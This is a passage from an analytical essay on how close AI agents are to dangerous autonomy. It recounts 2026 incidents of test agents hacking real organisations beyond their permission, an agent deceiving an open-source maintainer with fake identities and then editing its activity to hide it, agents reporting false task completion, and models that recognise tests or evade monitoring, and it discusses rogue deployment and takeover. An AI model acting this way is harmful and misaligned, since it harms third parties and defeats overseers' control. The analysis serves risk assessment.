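A better objection is that "halfway" has no clear unit. Cotra was comparing agents' misbehaviour in July with their misbehaviour six months earlier, in scale, cooperation, ambition and deception. We can't tell from a large change in behaviour how much ability is still missing. The remaining steps would require agents to deceive people who were looking for them, which the July agents hardly tried to do. According to Astral Codex Ten, the writer Samuel Hammond distinguishes an AI that misbehaves from a truly rogue one, which has escaped its servers and is evading human control. By that standard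 the July agents only misbehaved, because they were still running on OpenAI's computers in tests that OpenAI had started.

For the same reason, the attack doesn't quite count as a rogue deployment. OpenAI knew the agents were running, but not what they were doing. Still, some of what happened came close. OpenAI's repairs in early July kept agents off the internet for only a day or two after testing resumed, because the new agents found another way out. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access. Access therefore passed from one model to another even though no single agent had kept it, which is a small version of what Cotra fears.

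The agents also left an enormous trail and overloaded a server, yet OpenAI still took weeks to understand what was happening. Agents that were trying to hide might have lasted longer, or they might have found hiding much harder than hacking, as METR's assessment and Irregular's tests suggest. The attack is some evidence that agents could set up a rogue deployment inside a poorly monitored company, but it is weak evidence about whether they could survive a serious search, because nobody at OpenAI was searching for them until 19 July and OpenAI began stopping the tests soon after.

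### A score of zero on the follow-up test

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible hacking task goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also found that running a model inside ChatGPT's production software, with its standing instructions, could make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym.

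If these results carry over to other situations, companies can train much of this behaviour away within weeks. A drop from 48% to zero is too large to be luck in any test of reasonable size, but the true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were one run in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to rule that rate out with 95% confidence, and a company that started 20,000 agents could expect about 20 of them to misbehave. In July, a single agent's message was enough to start the main message board.

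The result may also be specific to the test. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI updated it to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the card also describes outside evaluations in which Astra created fake identities and tried to plant malicious code in simulated software projects. Forkast reports that when Astra was set to a high level of reasoning, the evaluator Apollo Research found signs in 41.1% of samples that the model knew it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

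OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that asked the models to evade monitoring. Astra still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. So the newer model appears much less likely to go beyond its permission, but people reading its reasoning might be less likely to notice if it did.

### Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models

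OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

Anthropic told its models that the exercise was a simulation with no internet connection, but they had internet access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment. The three models behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real.

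- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the systems were real, and it carried on. It obtained logins and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used logins from it to get further into that company's systems. It had noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.
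- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself when it realised that the target was real.

The models used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, so these breaches are weak evidence of the upper limit of their hacking ability. They are better evidence of how a false belief can turn an acceptable action into a harmful one. Anthropic considers them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That is fair for most of what happened, but less so for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had recognised as real. Anthropic is encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend.

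Nobody noticed the breaches at the time. Anthropic found the earliest, from April, in late July, and the two organisations it had managed to contact by 30 July had not detected the intrusions either. The number of known incidents therefore depends heavily on who has looked. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other cases, across all the major AI companies, of agents acting against the clear intentions of their developers or users.

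### Fake identities in a government test

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and traced it to the hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 went beyond its task. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

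In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

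This is new evidence about agents' ability to deceive people, which cyber ranges don't test. The attempt failed, but AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. An agent that can easily invent identities can try the same approach on many people.

Agents went beyond the test in 8% of AISI's runs, while Anthropic's review found breaches in about one run in 23,500. The conditions of AISI's test probably explain much of the difference. AISI deliberately left the internet on and the safeguards off, but it had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, though agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

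Even the 8% is hard to generalise from. Most of the actions came from one long line of activity, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left for them, so the ten runs were not independent. The activity went on for about three days before the alert. AISI then ended every run within an hour, and it does not report any resistance. Its agents did not try to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

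The summer's incidents are unlikely to have been a publicity stunt to show how powerful the new models were, although Pinsent Masons mentions commentators who suspected this. Hugging Face reported the attack on its systems five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and AISI is a government body that doesn't sell models.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In all of these cases the agents chose their own victims, whereas in an earlier case people chose them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.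 It banned the accounts it identified over the following ten days and published its report in November.

The operators got around Claude's training by pretending to work for legitimate security firms and splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People picked the targets and decided when to start exploiting a weakness, when to use stolen logins and what data to take.

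The 80% to 90% figure measures the AI's share of the effort, not the share of such campaigns it could have run alone. A few minutes of human judgement may have determined whether an operation succeeded. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have logins that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

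The agents that attacked Hugging Face ten months later went through the same stages without a person approving any of them. They exploited weaknesses, used logins they had found and took private data. So by July 2026 agents could complete an attack of this kind without human approval, at least against one company. They still made large mistakes, since they targeted Hugging Face because of a false belief about a scoring program. But a state or criminal group would avoid that mistake by choosing the target itself, as the operators did in 2025.

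## Correcting test results for real conditions

Test scores measure how agents perform under conditions the tester chose, and the same agents may do much better or much worse elsewhere. To use a score in the calculation of *n* × *d*, we need to know how many doublings each difference in conditions adds or removes. For example, if a test overstates an agent's time horizon by a factor of eight, the gap is three doublings wider than it looks. Most of the estimates that follow are rough, and some differences can't be expressed in doublings.

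### Defenders who respond

The Astra models beat AISI's hardest cyber range with no security team looking for them. How much a security team would change the result depends mostly on how long the attack takes compared with how long the team takes to notice it. Suppose defenders have the same chance of spotting an intruder each hour. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours, so their chances of finishing unnoticed would be as follows.

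| Defenders' median detection time | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days | 96% | 88% |
| Two days | 80% | 54% |
| Six hours | 17% | 1% |

Research on self-copying agents cites a median detection time of ten days, and Hugging Face took about two days to shut out OpenAI's agents. The lack of defenders in tests therefore changes the results only a little for most organisations, and it matters less as agents get faster, but it changes the results completely for an organisation that reacts within hours.

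The calculation treats an agent as no more noticeable than the average intruder. This probably overestimates the agent's stealth, because models have done poorly on tests of it. But detection isn't the same as removal, as OpenAI's response to the June alert showed.

### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's time-horizon tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and are mostly scored automatically, so they leave out much of what makes ordinary work hard. In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR rated tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a mistake can be undone. Messiness hurt agents more than it hurt people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks that take a person a minute or longer, and argues that this should have been the main result.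 Those models are now far out of date. METR also found that agents were improving at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks. If that is still true, agents' time horizons on messy tasks are a fixed number of doublings behind those on clean tasks, but are growing just as fast.

Automatic scoring also overstates what agents can do. METR found that they perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result. It also found that many code changes pass SWE-bench, a test made from real software repairs, but would not be good enough to merge into the project, as *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* notes. In a January note, METR (2026) gives a reason to expect this gap, which is that developers can train models on any task that a computer can grade. Models therefore get a great deal of practice at the kind of task that testers find easiest to build.

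The best evidence on how much agents' test results differ from their performance in real conditions comes from inside the AI companies. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's agents did on work that its employees gave them. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. This puts their 50% horizon for real research at two or three hours, whereas GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's newer tasks was about a working week. If OpenAI's agents were about as capable as Astra, their horizon was roughly four doublings shorter in real conditions. Results also varied widely by task. The agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

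Naam compares 80% horizons and finds a larger difference, a little over five doublings. Faisal puts the real-world figures at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam also argues that the difference has grown since June. If so, agents are improving more slowly on real work than on tests, contrary to METR's older finding.

The 80% comparison is much easier to distort than the 50% one. Naam did not have METR measurements for all these models, so he estimated their horizons from a general index of benchmark scores. Some of the tasks employees give agents may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not score above 80%, and its 80% horizon would be close to zero. Four doublings is therefore a better working figure than five, at least for research and programming.

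The correction can be larger in other fields. In the January note, METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter (five to seven doublings) for computer use that depends on reading the screen, and attributes this partly to poor perception. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. An agent would face this kind of difficulty if it had to handle laboratory equipment, but not if it worked from a command line.

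### Judgement when feedback is slow

An agent trying to log in to a server learns immediately whether it succeeded, but an agent choosing a research direction, or deciding which of several officials it can safely deceive, may not find out for months. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is much harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to appear.

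Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this kind in METR's November update. In one task, models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The first result partly reflects a high standard. METR designs AI tests for a living, and a competent outsider might not have given it anything useful either. The models are also improving. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". So a model can get much better at this work while the number of its designs that an expert would use stays at zero. There are only a few such tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. Nobody can yet say how many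 doublings of time horizon would make up for the missing judgement.

METR saw the same weakness in two evaluations of unreleased Anthropic models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations. But on an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Claude Fable 5.1, but only on verifiable tasks.

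This is good evidence that agents are still weak at planning a long campaign. It is less reassuring about harmful work that gives quick feedback. An agent sending fraudulent emails, for example, learns from the replies which emails work, so it can improve by trial and error without much judgement.

### Errors that build up over weeks

Few test tasks last a month, so people estimate success rates for month-long tasks by extrapolating from shorter ones, and the result depends heavily on how errors accumulate. Take an agent with an even chance of finishing a 40-hour task. If its success rate falls with task length as gradually as GPT-5's did, METR's formula gives it a 24% chance at a task of 160 hours, about a month of work. If the agent is instead equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour, it has to get through four 40-hour stretches in a row, and its chance is 0.5^4, or about 6%.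 For a three-month project of 480 hours, the first method gives 11% and the second gives one in 4,096.

How agents perform in real conditions depends on whether they notice and repair their mistakes. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a February 2026 trial of six agents, four running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents ran day and night for two weeks, each with its own machine, persistent memory, email and a chat account. Twenty researchers gave them work and also tried to trick them.

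In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not. One agent agreed to keep a secret for someone who was not its owner, then disabled its own email program to protect the secret, without properly checking that the sensitive message was gone. In a long project, false reports like these are worse than ordinary failures because the agent builds its next steps on them and nobody knows there is anything to fix.

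The agents also rarely acted on their own. They could schedule future work but hardly ever did, and they kept asking for instructions even when told to act autonomously. Getting an agent to check email and reply when appropriate took several days, because it kept answering messages it had already answered. An agent that needs this much supervision could not run a hidden operation for a week.

But the trial is weak evidence about today's best agents. Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not estimate how often agents failed. They used an early version of the software, left out its recommended security settings and invited people to attack it. The agents also had no single long project to complete. Their passivity looks more like a product of training than a limit on ability, because five months later, in July, OpenAI's agents worked for days without anybody asking them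 to cooperate or telling them what to do next. One of the models they ran on had been trained for persistence. The false reports are harder to dismiss, since OpenAI's agents also acted on a mistaken belief about their scoring program and never corrected it.

### How tests understate agents

Evaluators usually have only a short time with a model, while anyone who wants to misuse it can spend months on it. For its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access for ten business days and used five tasks. This difference in time can make a published score too low, and so can four others.

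Companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. METR wrote its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November, 47 days later. If horizons double every four months, the rate on METR's original chart, they grow by about 0.4 of a doubling in that time. At that rate, a company that holds back a model for four months is one doubling ahead of what the public can test. This gap matters most for a rogue deployment inside an AI company, where agents may already be running on the unreleased model, and much less for a criminal who can't access it.

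Attackers can also spend more than testers do. METR limits the time and text an agent may use on each task, while some AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen. That would pay for more than 130 attempts at AISI's hardest range by GPT-6.2 Astra. The benefit of more attempts is limited, because an agent tends to fail the same tasks every time. GPT-5 sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on only about a third of the tasks close to its horizon. With more attempts, it could complete most of that third, which would raise its success rate on all tasks close to its horizon from about half to two-thirds. On GPT-5's curve, that is equivalent to a little more than one doubling of its horizon, provided that the agent can tell which attempt worked and failed attempts have no consequences.

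Agents that divide up the work may gain more than agents that only repeat it. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack thought the group of agents had reached milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its researchers often ran several coding agents at once, though people still set the priorities and judged the results. We have no figure from either case for how much a group adds.

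Better tools can make an old model more capable. In the February trial, the agents' scheduled tasks often failed to run until a software update on 10 February fixed the errors without changing the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better by 0.4 of a doubling with METR's newer testing software, though the difference may have been chance. A tool built for one kind of attack might add much more, as the adaptive worm's scaffold probably did. Because anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, a tool invented next year will work with the models people download today.

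### Which corrections apply to which harm

Adding all of these corrections together would be a mistake, because a fast cyberattack and a hidden operation lasting months have different requirements.

| Difference from the test | Fast computer attack | Months of hidden operation |
|---|---|---|
| Active defenders | Small effect where detection takes days | Large, because they have months to search |
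| Messy work | Smaller, because the agent can see whether it has got in | Large, perhaps four doublings or more |
| Weak judgement | Small if a person picks the target | Large, but nobody has measured it |
| Errors that build up | Small, because the attack ends quickly | Large |
| Unreleased models | Up to about one doubling, mainly inside AI companies | The same |
| Repeated attempts | About one doubling | Little help, because one failure may expose the rest |
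| Better tools | About half a doubling, possibly far more | The same |

For a fast attack on an ordinary organisation, the corrections that widen the gap are about as large as those that narrow it, so a good result on a cyber range may be nearly accurate. For a robust deployment, the corrections that widen the gap are much larger. An uncorrected programming score could make agents look four or more doublings closer to level 3 than they are.

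### Capability is not power

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case that the gap is large, and its argument doesn't depend on test conditions. They think that talk of "intelligence" confuses capability, which is what a system can do, with power, which is its ability to change the world around it (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Tests measure capability. Humans are powerful because of their tools rather than their raw intelligence, and people and organisations control who may use those tools. On this view, a more capable agent gains power only as people choose to give it some.

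Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to adopt AI slowly. In slides based on their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it and people adopting those products, and he sees a big gap between models and products. Safety-critical industries are especially slow to adopt new technology, and their operators can meanwhile use controls that would work even if an agent had bad goals. Under least privilege, for example, each program gets only the access it needs, and a circuit breaker automatically stops a process that exceeds set limits. Kapoor said in November 2026 that the models' poor results on METR's open-ended tasks did not surprise him. If the essay is right, time horizons could double many more times without bringing an agent much closer to controlling a power grid.

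*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that benchmarks can mislead, capable models may be unreliable, and adoption is slow in critical fields. It argues that AI may still change human life more than any earlier technology did. That may be true, but it doesn't show that an agent could get power nobody gave it.

The summer's incidents are a better answer. Slow adoption by hospitals and power companies doesn't slow an attacker, who needs only one way in. Nobody gave OpenAI's agents permission to use Hugging Face's systems. Least privilege and circuit breakers protect only the organisations that use them properly, and even OpenAI, which had strong reasons to be careful with these agents, let them reach the internet and its own research cluster. AI companies are also among the fastest adopters of AI, so slow adoption elsewhere is weak evidence of how much access agents have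 at these companies.

But the agents' power over Hugging Face lasted about two days, until people withdrew their access. Stealing a login is much easier than keeping control of an organisation whose staff can change the locks, call the police or unplug the machines. Breaking into Hugging Face's systems also doesn't show that agents could take over a power grid. The incidents show that agents can gain power people didn't mean to give them, but most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds for harms that require lasting control.

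### Whether intelligence brings control

Grace disputes a related step in the usual argument for AI risk, that systems far more intelligent than people would gradually gain more power and resources than people have. In Grace's view, humans came to dominate the world by sharing and accumulating discoveries, not through individual intelligence. Those discoveries let an ordinary person today do things that a Stone Age genius could not. Money, allies and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and an AI system may start with none of them. And more intelligent animals don't always control less intelligent ones, as with elephants and gnats.

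If this is true of superhuman systems, it should be even more true of the less capable agents in the argument from steady progress. It also fits what agents have done so far. The agent that tried to get malicious code into an open-source project had the skill to write the code, but it needed a maintainer's trust and failed to win it.

The best reply uses Grace's own explanation of human success. AI models learn from a large part of what people have written down, so they start with much of humanity's accumulated knowledge. They can also share discoveries with one another quickly, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board. An agent would still need money and allies, but it can steal money and may be able to get help by hiring or deceiving people. It can also invent a new identity when its old one gets a bad reputation, which a person can't easily do.

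This reply is more convincing about knowledge than about trust. Much of what makes organisations work is not written down, and agents that invent identities will make people more suspicious of strangers online. Even the July agents, which shared what they knew, cooperated clumsily. No agent has yet built up money and allies and kept them while people tried to take them away. Grace's argument is therefore a good reason to think that agents are a long way from taking control of institutions. It gives little reason to doubt that they could carry out a destructive attack that succeeds before anyone can respond, because the attacker wouldn't need to rule anything afterwards.

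### A checklist for new test results

1. **Model and date.** When did the tests take place, were the safeguards on, and does the developer have a stronger model?
2. **Help.** Who chose the target, and did the agent start with access, login details or a known weakness?
3. **Opposition.** Was anyone trying to stop the agent, and how does the length of the run compare with the time real defenders take?
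4. **Scoring.** Did a program or a person judge the result, and would the work be usable outside the test?
5. **Success rate.** Is it high enough for the harm in question, and does it come from many different targets or from repeated runs on one?
6. **Budget.** How much time, money and text did the agent have, and could a group of agents do better?
7. **Range of the test.** If the agent passed nearly everything, the score is a lower limit. If it failed nearly everything, could the test have picked up an improvement?
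8. **Missing steps.** What else would an agent have to do to cause the harm, and has anyone tested that?

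## Estimating how fast capability is improving

Correcting for real conditions changes *n*, the number of doublings left. The calculation also needs *d*, the time each doubling takes. METR's estimates of *d* range from about three to seven months. Four doublings would take one year at the fast end and more than two years at the slow end.

To estimate a rate, researchers choose a measure of capability and a period, fit a curve to the models released in that period, and check whether later models fall close to it. METR's measure is the time horizon, and its curve is an exponential, which becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

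log₂(*h*) = *a* + *b* × *t*.

Here *h* is the horizon of a model released *t* months after the start of the period. The slope *b* is the number of doublings per month, so the doubling time is 1/*b* months. A slope of 0.25 means one doubling every four months.

METR also tried a linear trend, which adds the same number of minutes every month, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, the exponential fitted much better than either. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. The early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. The exponential's good fit is therefore weak evidence about where growth will stop.

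### From seven months to 3.6

The first estimate, a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, comes from the March 2025 version of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). In January 2026, METR introduced a larger task set, TH1.1, and calculated doubling times for three periods on both the original and new sets. Brackets show 95% intervals.

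| Models released | Original tasks | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days, using the original estimates for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months, is 65 days shorter than the original seven months. On the original tasks alone, leaving out models before 2023 shortens it by 31 days. Switching to the new tasks shortens it by another 34, because METR's estimates for early models fell and its estimates for recent ones rose, which makes the trend line steeper. For models since 2024, the doubling time is 107 days shorter than the original, with 87 days due to the later period and 20 to the new tasks. So progress did speed up on an unchanged set of tasks, but part of the speedup in the headline figures comes from the new tasks.

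METR's November 2026 update, which used the still newer TH2 tasks, found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, as Faisal reports. That is about 110 days, which is within the January interval for models since 2023 and longer than the 89 days for models since 2024. Ten more months of models, tested on much longer tasks, stayed close to the faster trend, though this doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up again in 2026.

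Errors in the human times barely affect these rates. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of ErnestScribbler's analysis. The exception is a possible bias that nobody outside METR has the data to test for. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts, the longest tasks would take typical experts longer than METR's records show. Recent models' horizons depend on those tasks, so those models would have improved faster than the chart suggests.

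### How an estimate goes wrong

Measuring over a short period makes the estimated doubling time depend on a few models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and GPT-6 Astra had one of about 40 hours in September 2026. That is 5.3 doublings in 19 months, or one every 3.6 months. The doubling time would be 4.4 months if Astra's true horizon were 20 hours, and 3.0 months if it were 80 hours. Starting from GPT-4 in March 2023 gives a doubling time of 4.5 months, and the same errors would only move it between 4.0 and 5.0 months. The longer period gives a steadier estimate, but it includes progress made under older conditions that may no longer hold.

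ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but not much faster. Five months later, METR's estimate for 2024 and 2025 together, on the same original tasks, was 109 days. A few strong models released in the autumn were enough to change the picture.

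The choice of period also matters because difficulty rises unevenly along METR's scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for an AI than two-minute tasks. About three of the nine doublings since GPT-4 fell in that range, so they took little improvement. The doublings since early 2025 were all above it, and they came faster despite being harder. The recent speed-up is therefore probably larger than it appears when measured in minutes.

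Saturated tests are a bigger source of error, because they measure the newest models worst, and those models have the most influence on a recent trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours, and METR put Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. Those estimates imply a doubling about every two months, but the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with anything from no growth to a doubling every three weeks.

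METR fits its trend to models that were the best at the time of their release, which introduces a subtler error. If four models are equally good and each measurement contains some random error, the highest measurement will on average be about one standard error too high. This bias makes the trend steeper only because the errors have grown as the tests have run out of hard tasks. Suppose the standard error rose from 0.2 of a doubling to 0.8 during the 19 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Astra. Choosing the record-setters would then add 0.6 of a doubling to the measured improvement, and the true doubling time would be about four months instead of 3.6.

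It also matters which models go into the comparison. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main result as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, redrew METR's chart with different groups of models. A one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also matched the data quite well. This second reading implies slower progress in future, because the jump wouldn't continue. Outsiders can't determine which reading is right, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

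### Measures that don't use human time

Any single test eventually becomes too easy to measure further progress. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, avoids this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, which new benchmarks can extend as models master the old ones. The index has no natural unit and no doubling time, but the points gained per year can show whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI's data show faster progress since 2024, about when METR's trend steepened.

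*general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to all such comparisons. It argues that benchmarks can rank models but can't measure the distance between them. One extra point might reflect a huge gain in ability or almost none, so nobody can say how fast AI is progressing until somebody justifies the scale. The objection is sound, and it applies to claims that progress has "doubled". It matters less for estimating when agents will reach a given task length, because that requires only that the next few doublings take about as long as the last few, not that each one represents an equal gain in ability.

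The cyber ranges don't provide a rate of improvement either. Results on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest range show roughly when models became able to get through it, but not how fast they were approaching that point.

A third measure is pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen before. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives OpenAI's figures and argues that they are key to understanding advances in AI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and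 by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

Capability as a whole almost certainly hasn't sped up sevenfold; if it had, every estimate of the time left would be far too long. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the increase ranges from four to ten times depending on the fit, and that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that point. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra text while working on a problem. Progress in that skill can raise test scores even when the loss hardly changes.

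gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account the steep line is a company catching up, and it should flatten when the backlog runs out. Anthropic's figures fit this explanation. Its loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less clear, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different text, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

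### Computing power, algorithms and reinforcement learning

Companies improve their models by training them with more computing power, finding more efficient algorithms, and adding reinforcement learning after pretraining. They also build better scaffolds and let models write more text before answering.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, doubling every 4.6 months. At that rate, a company can reach the same capability a year later with a sixth of the computing power. If computing power for training also tripled each year, the combined effect would equal an 18-fold annual increase in computing power, and algorithms would supply about 62% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

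Evidence from inside Anthropic also supports this. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the growth in capability in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outside estimates of its training compute have usually been too high. If outsiders overestimate compute for the newest models in particular, they also underestimate how much algorithms have improved, and the sixfold estimate may be too low.

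Algorithms and computing power are harder to separate than these figures imply. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help only large training runs. In an example with invented numbers, one method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Crediting the whole fourfold gain to the algorithm understates the contribution of computing power. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, during which the size of their runs changes little. The distortion in their own figures is therefore probably small, but it could be much larger over several years.

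The clearest sign that reinforcement learning improves capability separately from pretraining comes from OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan found the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on Epoch AI's index with almost no change in loss.

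### Which driver could slow first

The most specific argument for a slowdown is that reinforcement learning can't keep taking a larger share of training compute. When it used very little, a company could increase the amount tenfold at hardly any extra cost. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total triples. Its share rises to 3%, 11% and 37%, and in the fourth year it would need more than the whole budget. From then on it could grow no faster than the total, so its growth would fall from 3.3 doublings a year to 1.6. If time horizons depended only on reinforcement learning compute, their doubling time would roughly double.

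The arithmetic is right, but horizons also depend on other things. Companies can find more efficient ways to do reinforcement learning, as they did for pretraining. ryan_greenblatt also noted that the large spending increases of 2025 had not produced any very large jumps, which suggests that horizons don't follow this spending closely. And METR's figure of 3.6 months so far gives little support to the prediction that the ceiling would slow progress in 2026.

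Growth in total computing power may be the next to slow, because each increase costs more and needs more chips and electricity. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect growth in both training compute and the number of human researchers to slow. If Kaplan is right about algorithms, a chip shortage would slow progress less than it first seems. But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so algorithmic progress would slow too, probably later. AI that does part of the research could offset some of the slowdown.

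So reinforcement learning's share of computing power will probably stop growing first, then total computing power will grow more slowly, and then algorithmic progress will slow. The evidence doesn't show when any of these will happen.

### How past forecasts did

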